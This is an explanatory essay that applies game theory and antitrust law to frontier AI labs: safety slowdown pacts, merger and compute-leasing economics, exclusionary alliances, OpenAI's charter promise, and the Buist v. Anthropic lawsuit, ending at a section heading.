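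Amodei's own numbers support part of this objection. If Chinese models trail by about seven months, a slowdown of a year or two would use up the lead unless China also slowed down or the United States held it back. Amodei wants both coordination with China and export controls. He welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI. Lifland's plan has a similar problem, since China could respond to an American pause by racing, as the trailing state does in Roussel and colleagues' model. Lifland would then have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

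Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development. But a pact between OpenAI and Anthropic would need a limit that both can measure.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, everyone knows where the safety threshold is and how far each deployed model is from it. Real labs would have to agree on both, and each would prefer a measure that makes its own models look safe.

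Suppose the developers agreed to a limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. A lab could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much better at other things. Its rivals might not know that it was still racing, even if it published every number it had agreed to publish.

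## Why merging can cost the partners more than it gains them

Two labs that merge don't have to check whether the other is racing, because a single owner decides how fast both of them work. But in 1983 Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds found that merging firms often earn less together than they did apart, even though they have one fewer competitor.

Dunaway (2017) works through a case with three equal firms in *Horizontal Merger Paradox*. Suppose labs A, B and C sell the same service, and each chooses how much to supply. The highest price any customer would pay is 1 above the cost of a unit, and the price falls one for one with total supply. Each lab then supplies 1/4 at a price 1/4 above cost, so each earns 1/16.

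Now B and C merge. They used to supply 1/2 between them, but they now have reason to cut back, because neither has to worry about losing customers to the other. A responds to the higher price by supplying more. A and the merged lab end up supplying 1/3 each at a price 1/3 above cost, so each earns 1/9. That is less than the 1/8 that B and C together earned before. A's profit rises from 1/16 to 1/9, although A had no part in the merger.

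If M of N equal firms merge, they gain only if

M(N − M + 2)² < (N + 1)².

At least 80% of the firms must merge for the partners to avoid a loss, a result economists call the 80 percent rule. A merger of four labs out of five would only break even, and with ten labs, nine would have to merge to come out ahead.

A merger of all three labs is profitable, since they earn 1/4 together, or 1/12 each, compared with 1/16 each if all stay separate. But a lab that stays out while the other two merge earns 1/9, so each lab would rather let the others merge without it. As with a pact to slow down, whether a lab leaves depends on what it expects the other two to do afterward. If it expects them to separate, it expects to earn only 1/16, so it stays. If it thinks they are equally likely to separate or stay together, it expects 0.0865 by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos' method, which is slightly more than 1/12,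 so it leaves.

### Price competition and scarce chips

The paradox depends on how the outsider responds. Raymond Deneckere and Carl Davidson showed in 1985 that merging is profitable when firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price. Suppose each of three labs would have 100 customers if they all charged nothing. A lab loses three customers for every dollar it adds to its own price and gains one for every dollar a rival adds. If serving customers costs nothing, each lab charges $25 and earns $1,875. If B and C merge, they raise their prices to about $32, and A raises its own to about $27. B and C then earn $2,025 each, and A earns $2,231. Here A's price increase helps the merged lab, although A still gains the most.

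If the labs' models were identical, customers would buy the cheapest. The two labs left after the merger would still compete the price down to cost, so the partners would gain nothing from merging.

AI labs post prices, but their chips limit how much they can sell, so neither model fits them exactly. A shortage of chips makes merging more attractive. If A has no spare chips, it can't supply more than 1/4 after B and C merge. The merged lab then supplies 3/8 and earns 0.141, more than the 0.125 that B and C earned apart. But it earns this by leaving a quarter of its chips idle, and if it rents those chips to A, A can expand.

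### Savings from pooled compute

Martin Perry and Robert Porter gave another reply in 1985. Firms own scarce assets, such as factories, and a merged firm with both partners' assets can produce more cheaply than either could alone. For AI labs, the assets could be chips. If pooling cuts the merged lab's unit cost by s, the merged lab earns (1 + 2s)²/9 and the outsider earns (1 − s)²/9.

| Saving s | Merged lab (0.125 before, as two labs) | Outsider (0.063 before) |
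|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.03 | 0.125 | 0.105 |
| 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| 0.50 | 0.444 | 0.028 |

Merging is profitable for the partners once the saving s exceeds about 0.03, but it leaves the outsider worse off only once s exceeds 0.25. Between those values, the outsider gains from the merger. The outsider's own costs haven't changed, so it loses exactly when the price falls, which is when customers benefit.

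The saving s is measured as a fraction of the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the unit cost. Suppose that price is $100 and the service costs $50 to provide. Merging is then profitable for the partners if it cuts the cost by about 3%, and it hurts the outsider if it cuts the cost by more than 25%. If the service costs only $20 to provide, the partners need to save 12%, and they could not hurt the outsider even by cutting their cost to zero. Dunaway puts the savings that mergers usually achieve at 1 to 2 percent, which is too little to make the merger profitable in either case.

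AI labs could save more than that on training. Suppose each lab must pay for its own training run before it can sell anything, while a merged lab needs only one. Merging is then profitable if a run costs more than 1/72, which is 22% of what a lab earns before paying for the run. Frontier training probably costs well over that. But this saving doesn't make it cheaper to serve another customer, so the merged lab still cuts its supply and the outsider still gains. The merger could hurt the outsider only if the partners spend the savings on a better model.

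A merged lab may also be able to commit to a level of supply before its rivals do, for instance by signing long-term contracts for chips. Dunaway shows that this can make a merger profitable even without cost savings. If two of four equal labs merge and commit first, their joint profit rises from 0.080 to 0.083, while each outsider's profit falls from 0.040 to 0.028. The two outsiders then have a reason to merge as well.

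### Renting chips without merging

Labs can share compute without merging. Suppose B has chips it can't use well and rents them to C for a fixed fee, which cuts C's unit cost by s. All three labs keep competing. B and C together then earn (2 + 4s + 10s²)/16, which is more than the 1/8 they earn without the lease, however small the saving. With s = 0.05, they earn 0.139 with the lease and 0.134 if they merge. Merging is better for them only when s is above about 0.08. The lease hurts A however small the saving is, because C expands by more than B cuts back.

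Pooling compute doesn't always cut costs, even inside one company. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its others, and it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic instead. Two labs with different chips and software could easily have the same trouble after a merger.

SpaceX now makes more than half its money from leases like this, as Udinmwen reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026). Elon Musk has warned that leasing chips might be more profitable than developing new AI. In the model, the owner of the chips loses some sales to the lab that rents them, but the fee can more than make up for that.

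### Unequal partners

The paradox also depends on the partners having equal costs. If one has lower costs, the merged lab can save money by serving all its customers at those costs. In a market of three labs, this saving alone makes a merger profitable if the larger partner sells at least a third more than the smaller.

Reisinger and Zenger find in *The Competitive Effects of Mergers with Cournot Competition* that when firms compete by choosing quantities (Cournot competition), a merger's effect on prices depends only on the number of firms and the smaller partner's market share. A merger with a very small lab therefore has little effect on prices, so outsiders gain little from it.

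The merger of Cohere, a Canadian developer, with Germany's Aleph Alpha is one such case. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reports that they signed the agreement in September 2026 to rival OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it still needed regulatory approval. *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, puts Cohere's annual recurring revenue at $240 million, while Aleph Alpha earned less than €1 million in 2023 and had since moved from frontier models to software that integrates AI into businesses.

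The partners gave up little when they stopped competing with each other, and OpenAI and Anthropic can't expect to charge higher prices as a result. Most of the gain probably comes from an outside investor, the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. It is investing €500 million and will supply computing power through its cloud business.

### Which labs would merge?

The example so far has assumed that B and C merge. In 1990 Morton Kamien and Israel Zang modeled owners bidding for each other's firms and found that one owner can buy a whole industry only if the industry has few firms. Suppose A wants to buy both B and C. Each can refuse and hope that A buys only the other, because the remaining rival would then earn 1/9. If both demand 1/9 to sell, A pays 2/9 for a monopoly worth 1/4 and keeps 1/36, less than the 1/16 it already earns.

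The 1983 analysis assumes that firms outside the merger stay separate, as Currarini and Marini (2014) point out in *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games*, but outsiders can merge too. If four equal labs earning 0.04 each formed two pairs, each pair would earn 0.111 instead of 0.08. If only one pair merges, however, its earnings fall to 0.063, while the other two labs earn 0.125 between them. Those two would fall to 0.111 if they merged too. Each pair would therefore prefer that the other merge while it stays separate.

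Savings from merging can reverse this. In the three-lab market, once s exceeds about 0.12, a partner that gets half of the merged lab's profit earns more than the outsider, so no lab wants to be left out. At s = 0.25, B and C earn 0.125 each if they merge and split the profit evenly, while A earns 0.063. A could offer B 0.15 to merge with it instead and still keep 0.10. C could then outbid A, much as in the three-lab example with an empty core.

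In *Endogenous Mergers in Concentrated Markets*, Horn and Persson use ideas from cooperative game theory to predict which mergers will happen. They find that in markets with few firms, mergers tend to produce the arrangements with large total profits. If A and B could save more by merging than any other pair, they would be the most likely to merge. But total profits can also be high because customers pay more, so owners may choose mergers that a regulator would not want.

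Labs can also share resources and remain competitors. *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies* (Bloch, 1995) studies firms that form associations to cut their costs and then compete for the same customers. A firm proposes an association, which forms only if everyone invited agrees. The resulting associations are unequal in size and inefficient. *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi, 1998) finds that if each extra member cuts every member's unit cost by the same amount, N firms form two associations, the larger with (3N + 1)/4 members, rounded to the nearest whole number. Ten labs would split into eight and two, and five labs into four and one. With three labs, the formula gives 2½, and a pair and a group of all three are equally good for their members.

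For example, suppose the highest price is 18 above the unit cost of a lab on its own, and each partner cuts that cost by 1. The profits of five labs are then:

| Associations | Each member | Lab left out | All five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | – | 45 |
| Four labs | 16 | 1 | 65 |
| All five labs | 13.4 | – | 67.2 |

The four labs don't want the fifth to join because its cost would fall by 4 and each of theirs by only 1. They may also want to keep a rival weak. Here the fifth lab could pay the four to let it in, because it would gain 12.4 by joining and they would lose 10.2 between them. But if the highest price is only 12 above cost, the fifth would gain 7.1 and the four would lose 7.6, so no entry fee could satisfy both sides. Yi shows more generally that payments may not bring everyone in, because an association of the whole industry sells more at a lower price.

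These sizes depend on the assumptions. If the labs' products are different enough, all five labs join one association. If unit cost is instead inversely proportional to the size of the association, so that each extra member saves less than the one before, ten labs split into associations of six, three and one. Diminishing savings seem likely for labs that pool similar chips or data.

Yi also finds that all the labs end up in one association if anyone may join without permission. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998) shows that this result depends on the labs being equal. Suppose the costs of four labs fall by 1, 2, 5 and 6 respectively for each member of the association they belong to. No arrangement of these labs lasts. The first lab leaves an association of all four, because leaving raises its own costs by 3 but its rivals' costs by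 13 in total. The second lab then joins the first, the third and fourth follow, and the first leaves again. Frontier labs differ at least this much in how well they can use each other's chips and methods, so opening an association to everyone may not keep them together.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's 2018 Charter makes a promise that works much like a merger. OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

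Suppose OpenAI is one of three equal labs and keeps this promise by giving its chips to one of the others. To leave OpenAI no worse off, the lab it assists has to pay it 1/16, and that lab gains from the deal only if s exceeds 0.03, as in a merger. Unless s is above 0.25, the third lab gains without helping anyone. The third lab is also still in the race, so the promise would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety only if the two labs together were so far ahead that they could slow down without being overtaken.

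The promise in OpenAI's Charter to help a rival applies when OpenAI has fallen behind, which makes it easier to keep. A lab that is far behind gives up less by leaving the market, and a leader with lower costs can compensate it more easily. It is less clear whether OpenAI would agree that a rival is both ahead and safe enough to deserve help. The Charter has no outside judge, and a lab that wants to keep competing can always find something wrong with its rival's values.

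The promise is also hard to enforce. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its new for-profit company to adopt the Charter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) welcomes this but notes that the promise isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding. The certificate does, however, require directors to put the mission before shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security. If they treated helping a rival as such a decision, they could help even if it cost the shareholders money.

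Altman's *Our principles* (2026) doesn't repeat the promise. He expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds further. This cooperation is closer to one of Bloch's associations, whose members share what they have and continue to compete.

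## Alliances that last by keeping others out

A lab may gain from an association mainly because some of its rivals are not in it. Suppose nine labs compete for customers who spend 100 in total, and each lab's share is proportional to the quality of its model. A lab working alone has a model of quality 1. If m labs pool their research, each of them gets a model of quality m, though they still sell separately. The members then have a combined quality of m² and the other labs have 9 − m, so each member earns

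100m / (m² + 9 − m).

| Labs in the pool | Each member earns | Each lab outside earns |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 11.1 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 15.4 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 11.1 | – |

A fourth member improves each founder's model by a third, from 3 to 4. But it also becomes a fourth seller of the best model, and the total quality on the market rises by 40%, from 15 to 21, so each founder's share falls. With n labs in the market, a single pool is best for its members when it has about √n members.

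If anyone may join, all nine labs end up in the pool, because an outsider always earns more by joining. Each lab then earns 11.1, the same as before any of them pooled resources. They stay because a lab that left would get only 1.5. If newcomers need the members' consent, the three founders refuse them.

However, the labs they refuse can form their own pool. Five of the other six would do best by pooling, and the founders would then earn only 8.6 each. Founders who foresee this let in three more labs. The last three labs then form a second pool and earn 6.7 each, while the six earn 13.3 each. The pool of six is an entrenching coalition because no member gains by leaving and the labs outside are worse off than if nobody had pooled. With entry fees, the pool can grow to eight. The ninth lab can't buy its way in because total spending is fixed, so it would gain only as much as the other eight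 lost.

In *Stable Coalition Structures with Externalities* (1997), Yi found the same contrast between the two membership rules when a growing coalition hurts outsiders. When its growth helps outsiders, as a pact to slow down often does, letting anyone join makes little difference.

### Paying others to refuse an entrant

Incumbents can also keep a newcomer out by making contracts with the firms it depends on. In *Naked Exclusion* (1991), Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley showed how this works with "naked" contracts, whose only purpose is to exclude a rival.

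Suppose an entrant needs at least two of three customers to cover its fixed costs. If entry fails, the incumbents can charge more and gain 12 on each customer, or 36 in total. Each customer loses 15, more than the incumbents gain from it, because higher prices also make it buy less. Compensating all three customers for giving up the entrant would cost the incumbents 45, which is more than the 36 they would gain. But they can block entry by paying just two customers 15 each, which costs 30 and leaves them with 6. Those two customers break even and the third loses 15 uncompensated, so the customers and incumbents together lose 9.

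Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston (2000), in *Naked Exclusion: Comment*, showed that exclusion can be even cheaper if the incumbents approach customers one at a time. If the first customer refuses, the incumbents can profitably sign the other two for a total of 30. Refusing would not save the entrant, so the first customer signs for next to nothing. The second does the same, because the incumbents could sign the third for 15. The incumbents keep almost all of the 36, and the customers lose almost all of the 45. Exclusion pays when the incumbents gain more than 5 per customer, compared with more than 10 when they make all the offers at once.

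The classic objection, from Robert Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), is that customers won't sign away competition for less than it is worth to them. This is right if the three customers bargain as a group, because they would want at least 45 and the incumbents can't pay more than 36. A group of two would sell, since together they lose 30.

An efficient entrant could also outbid the incumbents. The incumbents can pay two customers up to 18 each, and entry is worth 15 to each customer. The entrant's cheapest way to keep the customers is to offer all three slightly more than 3 each on top of that, or about 9 in total. This works if the entrant expects to earn more than 9, the customers believe it will deliver, and it already exists when they sign. A start-up that can't raise money until it has secured its suppliers will often fail to meet the last two conditions.

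### Clouds, chips and data

In AI, incumbents would mostly pay suppliers. If a new lab needs capacity from two of three cloud companies, contracts that reserve two of them for incumbents will shut it out.

But when a new lab is shut out, a customer faces higher prices later, while a cloud company loses only a buyer and, during a shortage, can sell the same chips to somebody else. If turning the new lab away costs each cloud company 3 instead of 15, excluding it costs the incumbents 6 instead of 30. A lab might sign the same contract for reasons unrelated to exclusion, though. It may reserve every available chip simply because it needs them, and the new lab would still be shut out.

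Chip supply is too concentrated to fit the model well. Felstead cites a description of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, as having a "near monopoly". An alliance can't play a sole supplier off against others, and that supplier bears the whole loss from having fewer buyers, so Bork's objection applies. The risk of exclusion is greater if the supplier also competes with the newcomer, because it then has its own reason to refuse the newcomer. Even so, SpaceX rents computing capacity to two of its AI rivals.

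Data owners are better suited to an alliance that keeps rivals out. There are thousands of them, and each is too small to decide whether a new lab succeeds, so each might sign an exclusive licence cheaply. An ordinary licence wouldn't keep other labs out, because the owner could sell them the same data. A lab that can't get the data may still distill a model trained on it or generate substitute data.

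### What the competition authorities found

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies obtained equity and shares of revenue, along with some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to be exclusive suppliers. The developers agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

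The staff warned that such deals could make chips and engineers harder for other developers to get, and could make it costly for the partners to switch clouds. They also warned that the deals could give the cloud companies technical and business information that their rivals lacked. The staff did not determine whether the partnerships had kept out any new developers, or estimate how many.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also left the question open. In March 2025 it closed its review of Microsoft and OpenAI because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but didn't control it, so the merger rules didn't apply. It had closed its reviews of Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic in 2024, also for lack of jurisdiction. Its separate inquiry into cloud services, which ended in July 2025, found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power and that fewer than 1% of customers switched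 provider in a year. These findings support the worry about switching costs, but they concern cloud customers in general, and a frontier developer has much more bargaining power than most of them.

ChatGPT subscribers made a related argument in court. The *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025) alleges that a secret agreement with Microsoft restrained OpenAI and inflated ChatGPT's prices. It says those prices reached 100 to 200 times competitors' prices per token (the unit of text that models process) during a price war in February 2025. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the antitrust claim in what appears to be the same suit, but refused to send the case to arbitration.

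Exclusivity has also been hard to keep. Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025 in return for a right of first refusal on new capacity, then gave up that right in October. Anthropic has both Amazon and Google as investors and also rents capacity from SpaceX. When developers need more chips than any one partner can supply, an exclusive contract holds back the partner as much as its rivals. However, these developers were already large, so their experience can't show whether other labs never got started because they couldn't find chips.

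### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains their theory of harm, a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a service that would have been worth $25 under competition but is worth $22 because of an agreed slowdown. The subscriber loses $3 a month even though the price is the same. The plaintiffs want three times their losses and an order to end the alleged agreement. They concede that the slowdown has not yet affected any product the companies sell.

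The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that it contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs allege that Amodei's essay was the offer and that the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis were the acceptance. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. Altman had answered that OpenAI need not wait for a waiver, which they cite as evidence of intent.

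Praise for a rival's essay seems weak evidence of an agreement. Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination, in which rivals only adapt to each other, as a violation of Section 1. The plaintiffs have better evidence in a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who said the company had already worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. They still have to show that these contacts produced an agreement about speed, not only about testing or security.

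As of Levine's last update, on 3 October, none of the four companies had responded to the complaint and no judge had certified a class. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December.

### Does a safety pact protect its members?

The plaintiffs, as customers, complain that rivals slowed down together. Critics make a different charge, that safety pacts protect incumbents. A slowdown alone doesn't support that charge, because if the leaders slow down and others don't, the others catch up.

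A pact protects its members from competition if it also restricts outsiders or raises their costs. Suppose every frontier lab must pay 5 a year for audits. A leader earns 50 before that cost and would lose 10 if a newcomer entered the market. The newcomer expects to earn 4 before paying for audits, so the requirement keeps it out. The leader makes 45 with the audits and would have made 40 without them. The leader would gain even if the audits were excellent and everyone who proposed them sincerely feared a disaster.

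Critics can point to Amodei's own essay, which the complaint quotes as saying that coordination would let labs slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A pact among the labs might be enough to preserve their advantages over each other, but to keep their advantage over everyone else, they have to slow down everyone else too. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition (Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). President Trump had the opposite doubt, and asked why the industry's leaders wanted regulation that could bankrupt them.

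Constantin (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that Zuckerberg declined to join the others partly on grounds of competition and liability. Microsoft hadn't publicly accepted the proposal either, and neither it nor Meta is a defendant. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, nevertheless called the industry's turn to safety responsible and denied that it was self-interested.

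The developers reply that no lab can usefully slow down alone. The July statement by AI company employees had already mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In an essay on AI that builds its own successors, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would change which lab was ahead without giving the world a process for deciding what to do next. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds the example of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all labs to pause for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused.

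The plaintiffs say they don't object to each company slowing down on its own, or to the companies asking Congress for an exemption. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, when risk is in the middle range, a leader slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same, so relying on each company to act alone may fail. Asking Congress is sound in principle, but Hawley's answer suggests the request would probably fail.

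### Which agreements the law might allow

American courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering the justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might treat a coordinated pause as illegal per se because it limits output. Two labs would run the same risk if they agreed to set a minimum price for their safest models, or to split the market so that one served businesses and the other served consumers.

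Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding endangered the public, and the court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act.

The risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023 that when a lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that lab should pause, and other labs should then pause work on similar models. Felstead assesses four versions of their scheme. The last column of the table applies the theory of self-enforcing pacts.

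| Version | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead | Would labs keep to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself | Low, since there is no agreement | Only if each fears the danger enough, or expects the others to pause |
| The labs sign a contract | Considerable, possibly illegal *per se* | More likely, since they can check and punish each other |
| Each lab signs separately with the same auditor | Easier to defend, but one lab's failure still stops another's work | More likely, if the auditor detects violations quickly |
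| A law requires the pause | None for complying | Likely where the law applies, but it doesn't bind foreign labs |

A contract needs commitments, notification, checks and penalties to last. Felstead points out that these features would also prove to a court that an agreement exists. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and start assisting it has a similar problem. OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's agreement, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help, and a court might see that acceptance as an agreement to restrict output.

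The prospect of a lawsuit therefore penalizes joining. In the ten-lab example, the self-enforcing pact had three members and each gained only 5, so an expected legal bill of more than 5 per member would end it. A pact of all ten, in which each lab gains 75, could survive a much larger bill if the members believed that one departure would dissolve it.

Felstead proposes several remedies, some of them in Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*:

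- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees joint research the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act excludes agreements that restrict output, so he would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers, with a time limit and outside review.
- Congress could exempt the exchange of information about AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015.
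- The Justice Department and the FTC could issue new guidelines for collaboration between competitors to replace those they withdrew in December 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry on the subject.
- Labs could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they carry it out.

The last two are quicker, but they wouldn't have prevented the Buist suit, because private plaintiffs can sue whatever the agencies think. The old guidelines would not have helped frontier labs much. They protected collaborations with at most 20% of a market, or joint research that faced at least three independent rivals, and a pact of the leading labs would probably fail both tests. The exemption for exchanging information has the best prospects, because there is a precedent for it and Congress wouldn't have to approve a limit on output, but it would leave a contract to pause as risky as before.

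Felstead would limit the purpose and length of the exception for pauses. Congress could also require the members to let any developer join on the same terms, so that they couldn't keep shared safety research to themselves and use it to extend their lead. That would help a new lab only if it could afford the terms. In the example with audits, the newcomer would be free to join but would stay out unless the larger labs paid for its audit.

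## Agreements whose members' alternatives keep changing

If three labs divide 100 a year into 40 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C, the agreement is stable as long as no pair could make more than 60 by leaving. Suppose that a year later B and C have learned to work together well enough to make 65. The agreement still gives them 60 between them, so they would gain by leaving. The division they signed is no longer in the core, which is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by leaving, but the labs could still satisfy every pair by giving A at most 35.

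An agreement is dynamically stable, or time consistent, if nobody wants to leave it at the start or at any later date. Petrosyan and Zaccour (2018), in *Cooperative differential games with transferable payoffs*, define this as each player still doing better, at every moment, by cooperating than by switching to acting alone.

Groups can leave too, and Kranich, Perea and Peters extended the core to cover this in *Core concepts for Dynamic TU Games* (2005). Their classical core allows a group to leave only at the start, while their strong sequential core allows it to leave at any date. The weak sequential core also allows departures at any date, but counts only credible ones, meaning those that later departures from the group would not undo.

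*A Note on The Weak Sequential Core of Dynamic TU Games* (Habis and Herings, 2010) gives an example that fits two labs whose strengths peak at different times. Together they make 100 in each of two years. Alone, lab A could make 90 in the first year and nothing in the second, and lab B the reverse. If they split each year's 100 evenly, each gets 100 over the two years, more than the 90 it could make alone, so neither leaves at the start. But after a year, B can get 90 by leaving and only 50 by staying. If A foresees this, it won't agree to share in the first year.

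The labs can solve this by changing when they pay each other. If A gets 90 and B gets 10 in the first year, and they reverse the shares in the second, each still gets 100 in total and B no longer gains by leaving. Habis and Herings assume that both players prefer a steady income, so they would like an even split better if they could bind themselves to it. (They also correct the earlier definition of a credible departure. Under that definition, players could be stuck with a bad plan because a third plan undermined the better one, even though the third plan would itself collapse.)

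### Paying members when they could leave

Petrosyan warns in *Cooperative differential games* that the standard solutions for one-shot games generally fail to keep cooperation the better choice over time. In 1979 he introduced a remedy, which is to schedule the payments so that members do better by cooperating throughout.

*Time-consistency* (Petrosyan, 2015) gives an example that works like a project passing through four labs. Each lab in turn can stop the project and take 5, which leaves the others with nothing. If none stops it, each gets 3, for a total of 12. Lab 1 prefers 5 to 3, so without a payment schedule it stops the project immediately. The schedule prevents this by paying each lab, at each step, the difference between its Shapley value in the project at that point and its Shapley value one step later.

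| Step | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 | Lab 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 lets the project continue | +5.17 | −3.67 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Lab 2 lets it continue | +0.58 | +4.42 | −5.00 | 0 |
| Lab 3 lets it continue | −0.42 | −0.42 | +6.08 | −5.25 |
| Lab 4 lets it continue | −1.58 | −1.58 | −1.58 | +4.75 |
| The project is finished | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Total | 6.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

When lab 3's turn comes, it expects another 7.50 if it continues and 5 if it stops. The other labs also expect more than 5 at their turns if they continue. But lab 3 has to pay 5.75 before it receives anything, so the schedule works only for labs with cash or credit. The schedule also gives lab 1 almost four times as much as any other lab, only because lab 1 could have stopped the project first.

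Whether a contract is self-enforcing at every date depends on how much the parties care about the future. *The Strong Sequential Core for Stationary Cooperative Games* studies players whose circumstances change at random. It shows that, under certain conditions, if the players are patient enough, there is a division that no group ever wants to leave.

Suppose two labs make 100 a year together, and a coin toss each year decides which of them could make 90 alone that year while the other could make nothing. A lab that leaves can't come back, so it expects 45 a year from then on. Under an even split, the lab that could make 90 alone gains 40 now by leaving and loses 5 in every later year. It stays only if it values next year's money at 89% or more of this year's. If that lab gets 80 instead of 50, it gains only 10 by leaving, and 67% is enough. Each lab still averages 50 a year.

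Payments can also change what members could do alone. In Lehrer and Scarsini (2012), *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games*, a firm needs income to maintain its technology, so the way income is divided in one year affects each firm's productivity in the next. With one choice of parameters, a firm that receives nothing keeps half of its productivity, and a firm that receives 3 keeps 84%. A pool that pays a member well to keep it may therefore make that member better able to operate alone.

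### When nothing paid today is enough

A schedule can't repair every agreement, because members may not have enough to give when it matters. Powell (2006) uses this in *War as a Commitment Problem* to explain why states sometimes fight even though each knows how strong the other is and both would do better under a settlement.

Suppose A and B make 100 a year together for two years. If B leaves now, it gets 70 a year, for a total of 140. If it stays, A will grow so much stronger that B can get only 20 next year. Even if A gives B all of this year's 100, B ends up with only 120, so it leaves. If A then makes 20 a year alone, both would have done better by staying together and splitting the two-year total into 150 for B and 50 for A. But that split requires A to give B 50 next year, when A will have no reason to give more than 20.

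If B stays, it loses 50 next year, but A can raise B's income this year by at most 30. The agreement fails because the shift in power is larger than what A can pay now. Powell's general condition compares the shift in one period with the bargaining surplus, which is the amount the two sides can divide beyond what each could get alone.

For states that care almost as much about the future as the present, war is certain if the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. This threshold is about 11 percentage points if fighting destroys 10% of the prize, and about 43 points if it destroys 30%. Partners who would lose a lot by separating can therefore stay together through larger shifts in power.

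A and B could repair their agreement in several ways:

- **Equity.** A promises B half of its shares at the end of the first year. Next year B gets 20 from the partnership and half of A's 80, so A needs to pay it only 80 this year.
- **A long contract.** A agrees to pay B 80 this year and 60 next year. A would gain 40 by breaking the contract in the second year, so a court must be able to make it pay at least that much in damages.
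- **Slower growth.** If B could still get 40 next year, all of this year's 100 would be just enough to keep it.
- **Borrowing.** A borrows 20 against next year's income and pays B 120 this year.

Companies can use all four, but the first, second and fourth need a court that can protect a shareholder or a lender. Two rival states have no such court, so Powell's problem is more serious for them.

Partners can also cause the shift themselves by sharing something that makes one of them stronger. Powell discusses James Fearon's finding that states can make a series of small concessions to avoid war over territory that strengthens whoever holds it, as long as each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. A concession that changes the balance suddenly, such as a mountain pass, is dangerous. Handing over a model's weights also changes the balance suddenly, but a lab can supply chips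 by the hour, which keeps each change small.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

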